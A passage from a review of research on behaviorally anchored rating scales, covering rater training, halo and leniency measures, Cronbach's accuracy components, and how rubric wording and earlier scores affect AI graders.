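Research on the halo effect raises a different difficulty. The National Research Council reports that scores on separate criteria mostly follow the rater's overall evaluation and add relatively little to it. It concludes that very general and very job-specific criteria can be expected to give similar results. If so, carefully derived criteria may not help much either, and anyone who doubts the value of anchors should, to be consistent, doubt the value of those criteria too.

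### Frame-of-reference training

If the problem is how raters judge, one remedy is to train them. Early programs warned raters about halo and leniency and reduced those errors, but Pulakos counts five studies in which the programs had virtually no effect on accuracy. This can happen because some employees really are good at several things, and a rater who has learned to avoid giving similar scores will rate those employees inaccurately.

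Frame-of-reference training instead teaches raters a shared standard, usually in a session of 45 to 90 minutes. The trainer first explains that the job has several distinct aspects and that raters should watch for behavior relevant to each. The trainees then receive the rating form and go through the definition of every criterion. Next, the trainer describes examples of behavior and discusses what level of performance each represents. The trainees then watch a recorded performance, score it and compare their scores. Finally, the trainer gives the correct score for each criterion and explains it.

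Suppose five helpline managers watch a recorded conversation and score the volunteer's empathy as 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The manager who gave a 5 liked the volunteer's warm tone. The one who gave a 2 noticed that the volunteer never asked about the caller's children. The trainer says the correct score is 3, because warmth earns some credit but a 4 requires advice that fits this caller. The managers now know how to weigh tone against fit, and they can apply that to conversations that resemble none of the examples.

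Much of this training relies on the same idea as BARS. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) describes the reasoning as similar, since both methods use examples to give raters common points of reference. Training adds practice and correction, so a trainee who misreads an example learns of the mistake within minutes, while a rater who misreads a printed anchor may go on misreading it for years. The success of this training is therefore poor evidence against behavioral examples, though it suggests that printing them on a form may not be enough. Kocielnik and colleagues used a similar correction when they added remarks that GPT-4o had misjudged to its rubric as new examples.

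An employer pays to develop a BARS once for each job but pays to train every new rater. Hoffman and colleagues consider full training too expensive for 360-degree feedback, where each manager may have half a dozen raters.

The benefits of the training are less certain than its supporters suggest. The National Research Council described the evidence on rater training in general as mixed. It found that the effects of frame-of-reference and observation training in the laboratory were typically not large, and that nobody knew whether they lasted.

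### Pulakos's experiment

Pulakos suspected that the benefit of training depends on the rating format. A rater using a BARS judges how good someone's conduct was, while a rater using a behavioral observation scale mainly has to notice specific acts and count how often each one occurred. She doubted that one kind of training would suit both tasks.

She randomly assigned 144 undergraduates to six groups of 24. Half of the groups used a BARS with seven anchors for each of five criteria, such as resolving conflict and motivating the subordinate. The other half used an observation scale with 24 acts, each marked from 0 to "3 or more". All the students watched five- to nine-minute recordings of managers talking with a problem subordinate. Experts had supplied correct scores for both forms.

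For each form, one group received frame-of-reference training and another learned to count the listed acts. The counting groups memorized the acts, wrote them out from memory, and practiced keeping a mental tally without judging whether an act was good or bad. The remaining two groups spent the same hour and a half on an unrelated role-play exercise. Two of the eight recordings were used for practice, and the results come from the other six.

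The table gives the average distance from the correct score, where lower is better, and the agreement within each group, where 1 would be perfect.

| Training | BARS: distance | BARS: agreement | Observation scale: distance | Observation scale: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of reference | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Counting | 1.17 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| None | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

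Frame-of-reference training reduced the error on the BARS by about a third but did not reduce it on the observation scale. Counting practice halved the error on the observation scale and reduced it by less on the BARS. The effect of the training therefore depended on the form. However, neither kind of training improved accuracy on the BARS for the criterion of establishing rapport. The agreement figures follow the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because only one of the differences on individual criteria was statistically significant. With 24 people in a group, only a very large difference would have been.

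Pulakos suggests why counting helped with evaluation but evaluation did not help with counting. Raters who remember what a manager did can still work out roughly how good it was, especially when the acts resemble the anchors. But once they have categorized the manager as "effective", they tend to remember what effective managers do in general, and a count based on that memory will be wrong.

The experiment partly supports the skeptics. Untrained students had seven anchors for every criterion and still missed the correct score by an average of 1.36 points on a seven-point scale. But the same training helped with only one of the two forms, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to forget about the form and train the rater. A better summary would be that the form determines what raters have to do, and the training has to suit it.

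The study cannot show whether the anchors helped, because no group used a plain graphic scale. The 0.20 in the table also does not mean that the observation scale was more accurate than the BARS, since one distance is in counts and the other in scale points. In her dissertation, Pulakos also compared the accuracy of the two formats and found that no format, training program or combination was consistently best. The BARS ratings tended to be more accurate, but she advised caution about that result.

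The counting groups' gains may also have been inflated, because these groups memorized the same acts that the observation scale asked about, and two graduate students had already reworded those acts where necessary to match the recordings. All the raters were students who scored each manager soon after watching, so the results may apply better to job interviews than to a yearly appraisal.

### Objections to the reviews

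The main objection is that the reviews relied on poor measures of quality. Most of their comparisons judged a scale by its rating errors, assuming that fewer errors meant more accurate scores. Pulakos reports correlations between error and accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.26, and Hoffman and colleagues call conclusions based on such errors dubious. If they are right, the reviews leave open whether format affects accuracy.

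Hoffman and colleagues tested this directly by having 151 students rate two recorded managers. Every form had definitions of the criteria and a checklist of behaviors, and one version added examples of effective and ineffective conduct. The examples improved accuracy about as much as 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training did, although Hoffman and colleagues describe the effects of the examples as generally small to moderate. All the groups had the same criteria and definitions, so the result counts against the claim that the criteria supply the whole benefit. It is weaker support for describing every level, because the examples were labeled only as effective or ineffective, not attached to particular scores.

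Gorman (2021), one of Hoffman's co-authors, argues in a set of slides that formats do matter and notes that Landy himself lifted the moratorium in 2009. Gorman and John Meriac also organized a conference session titled *It's Okay to Do Rating Format Research Again* (2015). However, some of the studies he lists support his argument about format without showing that the anchors in BARS are worth the effort. In one, computer-adaptive scales, which choose each question according to the rater's earlier answers, were more reliable and accurate than both BARS and graphic scales. Others support comparing employees with one another rather than rating each one alone.

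Bernardin and Smith (1981) defended BARS by arguing that many scales given that name departed from the original procedure, which Smith had invented with Kendall. Raters were meant to use the scale throughout the appraisal period, recording what they saw and placing it among the anchors before they gave a final score. A researcher who handed out the finished form at the end of the year left out the part meant to improve observation. Pulakos accepts that such departures may explain why other formats sometimes did better than BARS.

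The defense is plausible, but a study comparing the accuracy of the full and shortened procedures would make it more convincing. If BARS works only when raters keep records all year, the employer also has to pay for that time on top of the cost of building the scale. A plain form might improve just as much if its users kept the same records.

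## The case that anchors can mislead the rater

Some psychologists have argued that anchors can make ratings less accurate, which is a more serious problem than wasting their developers' time. Raters may find that the behavior they saw matches several anchors or none, or an anchor may remind them of something the person did that was not typical of them.

### Conduct that fits two anchors or none

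Suppose a seven-point empathy scale for helpline volunteers has an anchor at 6 about asking a bereaved mother how old her children are, and an anchor at 2 about remarking that everybody loses a parent sooner or later. Over the year, one volunteer did both. His manager can cite an anchor for either score. She might compromise on a 4, but the anchor at 4 describes routine sympathy, which he never offers. If nine of his ten conversations deserved a 6 and one deserved a 2, his average is 5.6, but a manager who thinks one cruel remark outweighs nine kind conversations will score him much lower. The anchors cannot determine his overall score, because each describes a single act and the form has no rule for combining them.

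An uneven performer is hard to rate on a plain scale too. Vanhove (2011), in *Rating Accuracy and Cognitive Load Associated with the Distributional Assessment Model*, describes a remedy that works with or without anchors, in which the rater estimates how much of the time the person performed at each level. In one example, an employee performs at levels 1 to 5 for 15, 15, 30, 30 and 10% of the time. Her average is 3.05, but a single score of 3 would hide that she did very poorly 15% of the time. In Vanhove's experiment, raters who used this method agreed with each other more than raters who gave single scores. Their scores were also more accurate, but the difference was too small to matter much in practice. They also found the task more demanding.

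The opposite problem arises when no anchor describes what a volunteer does, such as listening quietly and ending each call by repeating back what the caller told him. Smith and Kendall expected raters to treat anchors as examples and reason from them, but Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Hauenstein and Foti on raters who mistake the examples for specific things to look for. A manager who reads the scale that way will find no anchor that matches this volunteer, and may give him a 4 simply because it is in the middle.

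Ordinary performers are the most likely to match none of the anchors, because few anchors describe middling performance. Many middle anchors are dropped because judges disagree about them. Byerly (2021), in *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, reports another reason from Hauenstein's later work. People asked for critical incidents mostly describe extreme ones, so there are few average examples to begin with.

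Walter Borman suggested in 1979 that anchors were too specific, and proposed more general descriptions of behavior. For a helpline volunteer, "Finds out about the caller's family before giving advice" would cover a bereaved mother, a divorcing father and many other callers. But more general anchors bring back some of the vagueness that anchors were meant to remove, since managers can disagree about how much a volunteer has to find out.

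### Anchors that jog the memory

An anchor can also mislead a rater when it describes something that happened but was not typical of the performance. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, Murphy and Constans (1987) had 180 people watch and rate videotaped lectures. The rating scales included examples of good or bad behavior that appeared on the tapes but did not represent the lecturer's overall performance. For example, one group's form might give as an example of poor teaching the one time a generally clear lecturer lost her thread, while another group's form might give an unusually good moment from a dull lecture. Half the participants read the scales before watching, and half read them only afterward.

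When the examples were unrepresentative, bad ones led to lower ratings and good ones to higher ratings, even though the teaching on the tapes was the same.

Some people read the anchors before the lecture and others read them after it, which helps to show when the bias arose. If anchors direct attention during the lecture, the bias should be larger among those who read them first, because only they could watch for the lapse and remember it. If anchors instead affect how people recall the lecture and choose a score, both groups should show about the same bias, because both had read the anchors by then. Murphy and Constans found no significant interaction between scale and order, so the effect of the examples did not clearly depend on when people read them. They concluded that anchors may bias recall but probably do not bias observation.

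This conclusion is only probable. With an even split, each combination of scale and order would have had only about 45 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on observation. The result also doesn't prove that anyone's memory changed. A rater might remember the whole lecture and still give a poor score because the form lists losing one's thread as poor and the lecturer lost hers. Hauenstein and Foti described this literal reading, which would also produce the same bias in both groups. Giving raters a full transcript while they score would help separate the explanations, because any bias that remained would be unlikely to come from forgetting.

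Other experiments do show that raters' memories are easy to shift. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people watched an average lecture followed by two good or two poor ones. When they had to wait before rating, their scores for the first lecture moved toward the quality of the later ones. Evans (2002) gave 223 people positive or negative feedback about a work group they observed. Untrained raters tended to report behavior that fitted the feedback, but raters trained to check where a memory came from did not show this bias.

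That training would help less against a misleading anchor. The lecturer did lose her thread, so a rater who checks the memory will find it genuine. The rater needs to ask how typical the lapse was, and a behavioral anchor doesn't help with that.

The bias appears to stay within one criterion. In two studies reported in *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, Murphy and Pardaffy (1989) manipulated the anchors for one criterion and examined ratings on others, some similar to it and some not. They found no spread to the other criteria in either study, and inferred that this kind of bias would not have a substantial effect on ratings in organizations. On a form with eight equally weighted criteria, a one-point error on a single criterion changes the average by 0.125.

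This is more reassuring about overall scores than about the lecturer's feedback on the affected criterion, which would still contain the full error. The total error could also grow if several criteria had anchors that happened to match unusual acts. The experiment shows that anchors can mislead raters, but it gives little idea of how often they do so outside the laboratory, because Murphy and Constans chose examples from the lectures that people were rating, whereas an employer's anchors usually come from many different employees.

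Piotrowski, Barnes-Farrell and Esrig published a replication and extension, *Behaviorally Anchored Bias* (1989). *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes* (Cambon and Steiner, 2015) cites it and the two earlier papers when discussing suggestions that rating format can affect both what raters observe and what they recall. The suggestion about observation does not fit well with Murphy and Constans's own conclusion.

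### Compound descriptors in AI rubrics

Biased recall is less of a concern for an AI grader, which has the whole reply in its prompt, but the grader might still give too much weight to an act that the rubric mentions. The risk should be greatest with long material, such as an hour of tutoring that contains one lapse. Kocielnik and colleagues scored surgical remarks one at a time, so a remark that matched an example was the whole performance and could not be untypical of it. A developer could test for the problem by repeating Murphy and Constans's design on a long transcript, using one version of the rubric that mentions an unusually good moment and another that mentions an unusually bad one.

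The matching problem carries over more directly, particularly when a level lists several requirements. In the empathy scale for the grieving mother's chatbot, the anchor at 4 was a reply that acknowledged the death and suggested wording for the children, without asking their ages. Suppose the developer wants to make this anchor more definite and rewrites it as three conditions joined by "and". The chatbot then replies, "I'm so sorry that your father has died. You could tell the children, 'Grandpa died on Sunday, and we are all very sad.'"

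| Score | Description | Why the reply does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Asks how old the children are, then offers a first sentence she could use with them | It does not ask their ages |
| 4, rewritten | Acknowledges the death and suggests wording for the children and invites the mother to say more | It does not invite her to say more |
| 3 | Writes "I'm sorry for your loss" and goes straight to a numbered list of tips | It has no list |
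| 2 | Explains how to register a death and mentions the father once | It does not discuss registration |
| 1 | Remarks that everybody loses a parent sooner or later | It makes no such remark |

The reply was a clear 4 under the old wording. It still meets two of the three conditions, but now no level describes it. A grader that reads "and" strictly will rule out the 4 and probably give a 3, although that description is wrong too. Another grader will choose the closest description and give a 4. Pulakos says the rater's task on a BARS is to select the level that best describes the performance, which favors the second grader's approach. A prompt that tells the grader to follow the rubric strictly may encourage the first grader's.

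More detailed anchors can leave more kinds of reply undescribed. Three conditions that a reply either meets or fails can combine in eight ways, so five levels that each describe one combination leave at least three undescribed. Four conditions can combine in sixteen ways, which leaves at least eleven undescribed.

Developers can close the gaps with a rule that counts failed conditions, as *PersonalPlan* does, so that every combination has a score. But such a rule weights all failures equally. In the empathy example, a reply that never acknowledged the death would get the same score as one that only failed to invite the mother to say more. A developer who thinks the first failure is worse has to write that into the rule.

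### Predicting the verdict without the reply

A rubric's wording might also influence an AI grader before the grader considers what the reply contains. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two benchmarks with criteria specific to each item. HealthBench contains medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and ResearchRubrics covers research questions. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded whether replies from other models met each criterion.

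The researchers then trained a separate classifier to predict these yes-or-no verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the reply. Most verdicts went the same way, so a classifier could reach high ordinary accuracy by always guessing the more common one. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on yes verdicts and the accuracy on no verdicts. Always guessing the same verdict gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50. On HealthBench criteria held back from training, the classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies. It also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics.

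This does not prove that the grader was biased, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose a grader that makes no mistakes scores 100 replies on each of two criteria. Ninety replies meet "advises seeing a doctor", but only ten meet "gives the correct starting dose of a second-line drug". A classifier that always predicts a pass on the first criterion and a fail on the second correctly predicts 90 of the 100 passes and 90 of the 100 fails. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, higher than any of the study's HealthBench results.

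The wording patterns the study found are ambiguous in the same way. Criteria that led to failing verdicts were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail". The grader may have reacted to those words, or clinicians may need more words to state a demanding requirement. The evidence would be stronger if a criterion's text predicted the grader's errors, measured against clinicians' verdicts on the same replies.

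Bagaria and colleagues recognized the problem of difficulty and ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one reply that met a criterion and one that violated it. The grader should have passed the first reply and failed the second, but did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. It was right about both replies roughly twice as often as it was wrong about both, so it was responding to them to some extent, but it was very unreliable.

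In the second test, the researchers kept the reply the same and had a model reverse the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for replies from Gemma and 32.2% for replies from Llama. In nearly all the other cases, the grader judged that the reply met neither version. Some of those verdicts could be correct, depending on how the model reversed the criterion. For example, a reply that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "recommends against antibiotics".

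These tests give good reason to distrust this grader. They do not show that the rubric's wording caused its mistakes, because a model that struggles to judge medical text would also fail them. The paper argues that model capacity is not the problem, but testing one small grader cannot establish that. The criteria also had no score levels, so the study is more relevant to rubric wording in general than to level descriptors.

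### Earlier scores as anchors

"Anchoring" has another meaning in psychology that is easily confused with this one. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The number pulled their estimates toward it even though it was irrelevant to the question. A behavioral anchor, by contrast, is meant to define a score for the rater.

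In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score affects AI graders. Eight models, none among the current leaders, scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. The texts stayed the same across three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

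Compared with the plain prompt, the third version lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and between 0.03 and 0.27 for five other models. It had no clear effect for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of texts that reached the acceptance mark fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

The number itself may not have been responsible. The third version also added an attempt number, and a low earlier score implies that somebody has already rejected the text. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, with almost no difference between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. That looks more like a reaction to an earlier rejection than a pull toward a particular number. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score, as ordinary anchoring would predict. The experiment did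 not test whether high prior scores would raise the ratings.

A warning to ignore the earlier information had mixed results. On the summary, the new score no longer varied with the prior score, but scores still dropped by 0.46 points overall, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyze each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. On one group of messages, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label.

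The graders had the same scoring guidance with and without the earlier score, so this is not evidence against describing the score levels. The effect of the earlier score matters more for systems that send a rejected draft back for revision and then grade it again. Kapetanovic and colleagues advise developers of these systems to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows.

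## Whether anchors improved agreement and accuracy among human raters

The most direct test of anchors compares raters' scores on two forms with the same criteria, one with anchors and one without. Two such studies appeared in the mid-1970s.

### The same criteria with and without anchors

In Burnaska and Hollmann's *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them one after another in their first year. The study compared three forms: a BARS of the kind Smith and Kendall had proposed, a form with the same criteria but no anchors, and a form with criteria the researchers had chosen in advance instead of deriving them. Comparing the first two forms shows what anchors add, and comparing the last two shows what carefully derived criteria add.

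The students were lenient on all three forms. Burnaska and Hollmann found some evidence that the derived criteria reduced leniency and made the scores reflect more of the differences between the professors. They credited these gains to the criteria, which the anchored and unanchored forms shared, so the result supports the skeptics' argument that most of the benefit comes from the criteria. Byerly later cited the study as evidence that BARS reduce leniency. That may be true of the procedure as a whole, but it is easy to misread as a finding about anchors.

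Borman and Dunnette's study of 23 US Navy officers, *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, found a small advantage for anchors on three of four measures. The measures covered leniency, halo, agreement between raters, and how well the ratings distinguished one subordinate from another. The anchored form also did somewhat better than a third form, which had trait-like criteria and no anchors.

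Borman and Dunnette found that the choice of form explained at most 5% of the variance in any measure. Between two groups of equal size, a difference that explained the full 5% would be nearly half a standard deviation, and an employer might well want an improvement that large if it cost nothing. But this is the upper end of what they found, and 23 raters are too few to estimate a small difference precisely.

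The Navy study is also unusual in having superiors rate their own subordinates. Ivancevich (1980), in *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems*, noted that many early comparisons used students and faculty members, and that only a handful of sound ones used managers and subordinates. An officer may have to keep working with a subordinate he rates low, which gives him a reason to be generous that a student rating a professor usually lacks.

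### Student teams and technicians

The clearest favorable result comes from students rating their teammates. Ohland, Layton and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Behavioral Anchors on Peer Evaluation Reliability*, compared three forms in undergraduate engineering classes over four years: a single item with anchors, a single item without anchors, and ten items without anchors.

Anchors significantly improved agreement on the single-item form. With four raters, its reliability was 0.78, not significantly different from the ten-item form's 0.74. Students could therefore answer one question instead of ten with no apparent loss of agreement. Ohland and colleagues then worked on a form with several anchored items, which they expected to be far more reliable.

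Part of that 0.78 probably comes from having four raters. If the figure describes the average of four students' scores, the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability changes with the number of raters, implies a reliability of about 0.47 for one student's score. A teacher who relied on a single teammate's rating would be taking a considerable risk, even with anchors.

The study also doesn't show which part of the anchors helped. When students give a single, unexplained rating of a teammate's contribution, each has to decide whether attendance matters more than good ideas. Anchors that describe people who attend, prepare and help others partly settle this, because they define the criterion as well as its levels. A two-sentence definition of the criterion might have achieved some of the same improvement. Burnaska and Hollmann's unanchored form already had carefully derived criteria,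 which may be why anchors added so little there.

Results from industry were less favorable. Researchers compared BARS with global rating scales, which ask for broader judgments, in samples of 74 technicians in the United States and 145 in Australia and New Zealand. BARS were no better on the spread of ratings, halo, stability when ratings were repeated, or correlation with an outside measure. The global scales had slightly higher correlations with the outside measure, and scores on their separate criteria generally overlapped less.

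The last result is a problem for advocates of BARS, because a form that describes each criterion specifically should make the criteria easier to tell apart. It is weaker evidence about anchors alone, since a broad scale and a BARS can differ in more than their anchors. Still, it suggests that an employer with a workable global scale should not expect to gain much by replacing it with a BARS.

### Why fewer rating errors can mean worse ratings

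These studies relied heavily on measures of halo and leniency, but a person's scores can also be similar across dimensions because she performs similarly on each. Suppose experts would give a helpline volunteer 4 for empathy, 4 for practical help and 5 for follow-up. One manager gives her 4, 4 and 4, while another gives her 2, 5 and 3. The first manager's scores don't vary, which counts as severe halo on the usual measures, yet they are wrong by only a third of a point on average. The second manager's scores show much less halo but are wrong by an average of 1.67 points. If each manager's scores were typical of a different rating form, a researcher who chose the form with less halo could recommend the less accurate one.

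Measuring leniency has similar problems. Saal and colleagues note that if half the raters score everyone too high and the other half score everyone too low, the average may fall near the midpoint. A researcher who checks only that average will find no leniency or severity, although every rater is wrong. When all the raters judge the same person, a researcher cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a high average means that the raters are generous or that the person is excellent.

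Researchers have used the same statistic as evidence of different faults. If one manager ranks Ana above Ben and another ranks Ben above Ana, some researchers have counted this as halo and others as poor agreement. When Saal and two colleagues analyzed police sergeants' ratings on two kinds of form, which form controlled halo better depended on how they calculated halo.

Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which ratings with more "error" were sometimes more accurate. One possible reason is that a general impression draws on everything the rater saw, so a manager who is unsure about a volunteer's follow-up may rate it more accurately by relying on that impression than by guessing.

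Halo can still be harmful. If a volunteer has excellent empathy but poor follow-up, a manager who gives her the same score for both won't tell her that her follow-up needs work. But halo makes scores less accurate only when a person's real performance varies across the skills being rated, and a researcher needs correct scores to know whether it does.

### Four ways for a score to be wrong

Correct scores are rarely available in a workplace, so researchers create performances for which they can establish them. Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, used videotapes of people performing two jobs. Fourteen expert judges carefully rated each performer on several criteria, and their ratings agreed very closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. Borman treated the average of these ratings as the true scores and measured how closely the ratings of 146 college students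 matched them. Such high agreement makes the average a sensible standard, but it suggests that the taped performances were clearer than much real work.

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach separated a rater's distance from the true scores into four components. In the invented example below, experts and four raters score two helpline volunteers on two criteria from 1 to 5. Every rater is wrong by one point on every score.

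| | Ana: empathy | Ana: practical help | Ben: empathy | Ben: practical help | Component with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | |
| Rater D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Elevation |
| Rater E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Differential elevation |
| Rater F | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Stereotype accuracy |
| Rater G | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Differential accuracy |

Elevation is the difference between a rater's overall average and the experts'. Rater D averages 4 and the experts average 3, so D is one point too lenient but gets everything else right.

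Differential elevation concerns how far each person is above or below the overall average. The experts give Ana an average of 3.5 and Ben 2.5, a gap of one point. Rater E widens the gap to three points by overrating Ana and underrating Ben.

Stereotype accuracy measures how closely a rater agrees with the experts about which criteria get higher or lower scores on average, across everyone rated. The experts think the two volunteers are, on average, equally good at empathy and practical help. Rater F gives them an average of 4 for empathy and 2 for practical help, as someone might who assumed that volunteers are kind but disorganized.

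Differential accuracy is how well a rater captures each person's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses, after removing the other three components. Rater G gives each volunteer and each criterion the correct average, but rates Ana higher on practical help than on empathy, and Ben higher on empathy than on practical help. In fact, Ana is better at empathy and Ben is better at practical help.

The four components account for the whole error. If each one is a squared distance, averaged over the people, the criteria or both as needed, then:

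average squared error = elevation + differential elevation + stereotype accuracy + differential accuracy

Each rater in the table has an average squared error of 1, all from one component. Most real raters will have error in more than one. Someone who gave Ana 4 for both criteria and Ben 3 for both would have an average squared error of 0.5, with 0.25 from elevation and 0.25 from differential accuracy. That rater shows complete halo but is still closer to the experts than any of the four in the table. Studies often report the square roots of the components. A lower number means a more accurate rater on all four components, including the last two, whose names suggest the opposite.

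Which component matters depends on what the charity plans to do. If it wants to promote its best volunteer, it would choose Ana using either Rater D's or Rater G's scores. For feedback, G is the worst choice, because Ana would hear that she needs to work on empathy, which is her strength. F's scores could lead the charity to send everyone on an unnecessary course about practical help. All four raters have the same average distance from the experts, so it would be hard to identify a form that improved only the feedback from that number alone.

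### Experiments with expert scores

Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) compared five promising rating formats using scripted videotapes of actors doing two jobs. He randomly assigned each of 123 college students to one format, with or without training meant to reduce rating errors. The training reduced halo unevenly across the two jobs but did not improve accuracy, so measuring halo alone would have made the training look successful.

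The format affected both halo and accuracy, but its effect on accuracy differed between the jobs, and Borman concluded that no format is consistently best. In his earlier experiment, students' accuracy in rating one job had also correlated only moderately (0.46) with their accuracy in rating the other. The format that does best in a comparison based on a single job may therefore not do best on another. The 1979 experiment also had only about twelve students in each combination of format and training, which is very few for ranking five formats.

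Researchers can use written descriptions instead of videotapes. In Parrill's *Revisiting Rating Format Research* (1999), 90 people read descriptions of hypothetical teachers and used computer-based forms to rate the teachers on several criteria. Format affected some measures of accuracy, so it can matter, but this result doesn't show that developers should add anchors. Because the effect was limited to some measures, a developer would also have to know which kind of accuracy matters for the ratings' intended use.

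In Hoffman and colleagues' laboratory experiment, 151 students rated two recorded managers. The experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of examples because nothing else differed between the forms. Three graduate students with extensive training as assessors had agreed on the correct scores. The table shows each group's average error on each of Cronbach's components, including the group that used the standard form after frame-of-reference training.

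| Component | Standard form | Form with examples | Standard form after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Differential elevation | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Examples reduced the error in all four rows, but the difference from the standard form was significant only for elevation and differential accuracy. Elevation improved by 0.08 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate measure, based on the correlation between the students' scores and the correct ones, rose from 0.62 to 1.03. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so these figures are probably transformed. If they come from Fisher's transformation, the usual one, they correspond to correlations of about 0.55 and 0.77, a much more impressive gain than the one in elevation.

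The examples seem to have helped students recognize each manager's pattern of strengths and weaknesses more than they helped with the absolute level of the scores. This makes sense because the examples were labeled only "effective" or "ineffective", which showed students what to look for but not whether it deserved a 3 or a 4. Training, which did include practice with correct scores, significantly improved both elevation and differential elevation.

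The conditions also favored the anchors. The experimenter read the examples aloud before the students watched the recordings, and the students rated each manager as soon as the recording ended. A supervisor who last read the form many months before rating someone may benefit less from it.

Hoffman and colleagues tried a similar form in the field, where supervisors and subordinates rated managers on an executive MBA program. The program used its original form for 131 managers in 2004 and 2005, and a revised form with definitions and examples for 190 managers from 2006 to 2008. The criteria explained 31% of the variance in ratings on the revised form, compared with 19% on the original. Random error fell from 50% to 40%, and the average correlation between criteria fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

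These are large improvements for a few lines of added text, and the raters were real colleagues. But the definitions and examples were added together, so the examples may account for only part of the improvement. The two groups of managers also came from different years. And without correct scores to compare against, it's impossible to tell whether the criteria became more distinct because raters saw the managers more clearly or because the new definitions encouraged them to score each criterion differently. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged this last limitation and ran the laboratory study partly to address it.

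### More anchors, or a different use for them

Byerly compared anchors at all five points of a rating scale with anchors at only 1, 3 and 5, the arrangement that some AI rubrics now use. The study randomly assigned 41 participants to the scale with five anchors and 36 to the scale with three. Participants watched lecture clips from six professors, each about one and a half to three and a half minutes long, and gave each professor 13 ratings. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far their ratings were from expert scores or in how much they overrated or underrated the professors.

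The experiment's design favored the five-anchor form because the four experts had used it to set the correct scores, but Byerly still could not detect an advantage for it. The samples were small. A simple comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Byerly also cites a 2020 study of job interviews by Iseral in which five anchors reduced overrating and underrating compared with three.

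Byerly also tested internal consistency, a form of reliability that measures how closely the different ratings of the same professor rise and fall together. This test was less helpful, because the forms differed significantly for two of the six lectures but in opposite directions, and because halo also produces high internal consistency.

Another way to improve a BARS is to keep the behavior descriptions but stop asking the rater to place a person on a printed scale. Borman, Buck and colleagues (2001), in *An Examination of the Comparative Reliability, Validity, and Accuracy of Performance Ratings*, tested a computerized adaptive rating scale that does this. The developers first give each statement a value for how effective the behavior is. The computer then shows the rater two statements, and the rater picks the one that describes the person better. The computer uses the answer to update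 its estimate of the person's level and choose the next pair.

For example, a manager might have to choose between "Helps a colleague when asked" and "Notices that a colleague is behind and offers to help". If she picks the second, the next pair can come from further up the scale. She never has to decide what a 4 means, and because she compares only two statements at a time, she doesn't have to deal all at once with a volunteer who matches anchors at both 2 and 6.

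In the experiment, 112 people rated videotapes of six office workers, using the adaptive scale and one of two more common formats. The adaptive scale reduced the standard error of measurement, which estimates how much a score would vary if the measurement were repeated, by 23% to 37%. Averaging 1.7 to 2.5 independent ratings would achieve about the same reduction. The gain in accuracy on Cronbach's measures was statistically significant, but its median effect size was only 0.08, which is tiny by the usual standards. The correlation-based measure of validity improved by 0.18 standard deviations, which is still a small effect.

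*An applied examination of the computerized adaptive rating scale for assessing performance* (Darr, Borman and colleagues, 2017) reports a field test in which 116 supervisors and 207 peers rated 126 military officers, using both an adaptive scale and a BARS. The adaptive scale reduced the standard error of measurement by 20% to 25%, but on some of the five leadership competencies, raters agreed with each other less when using it than when using the BARS.

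Both results can be true, because a series of comparisons may measure each rater's opinion of an officer quite precisely even when the supervisor and the peers hold different opinions. Which scale was better, the adaptive scale or the BARS, depends on whether the army wants a precise record of each opinion or a score that does not depend on who gave it. Comparing the ratings with correct scores might settle the question, but there are no correct scores in a field test of real officers.

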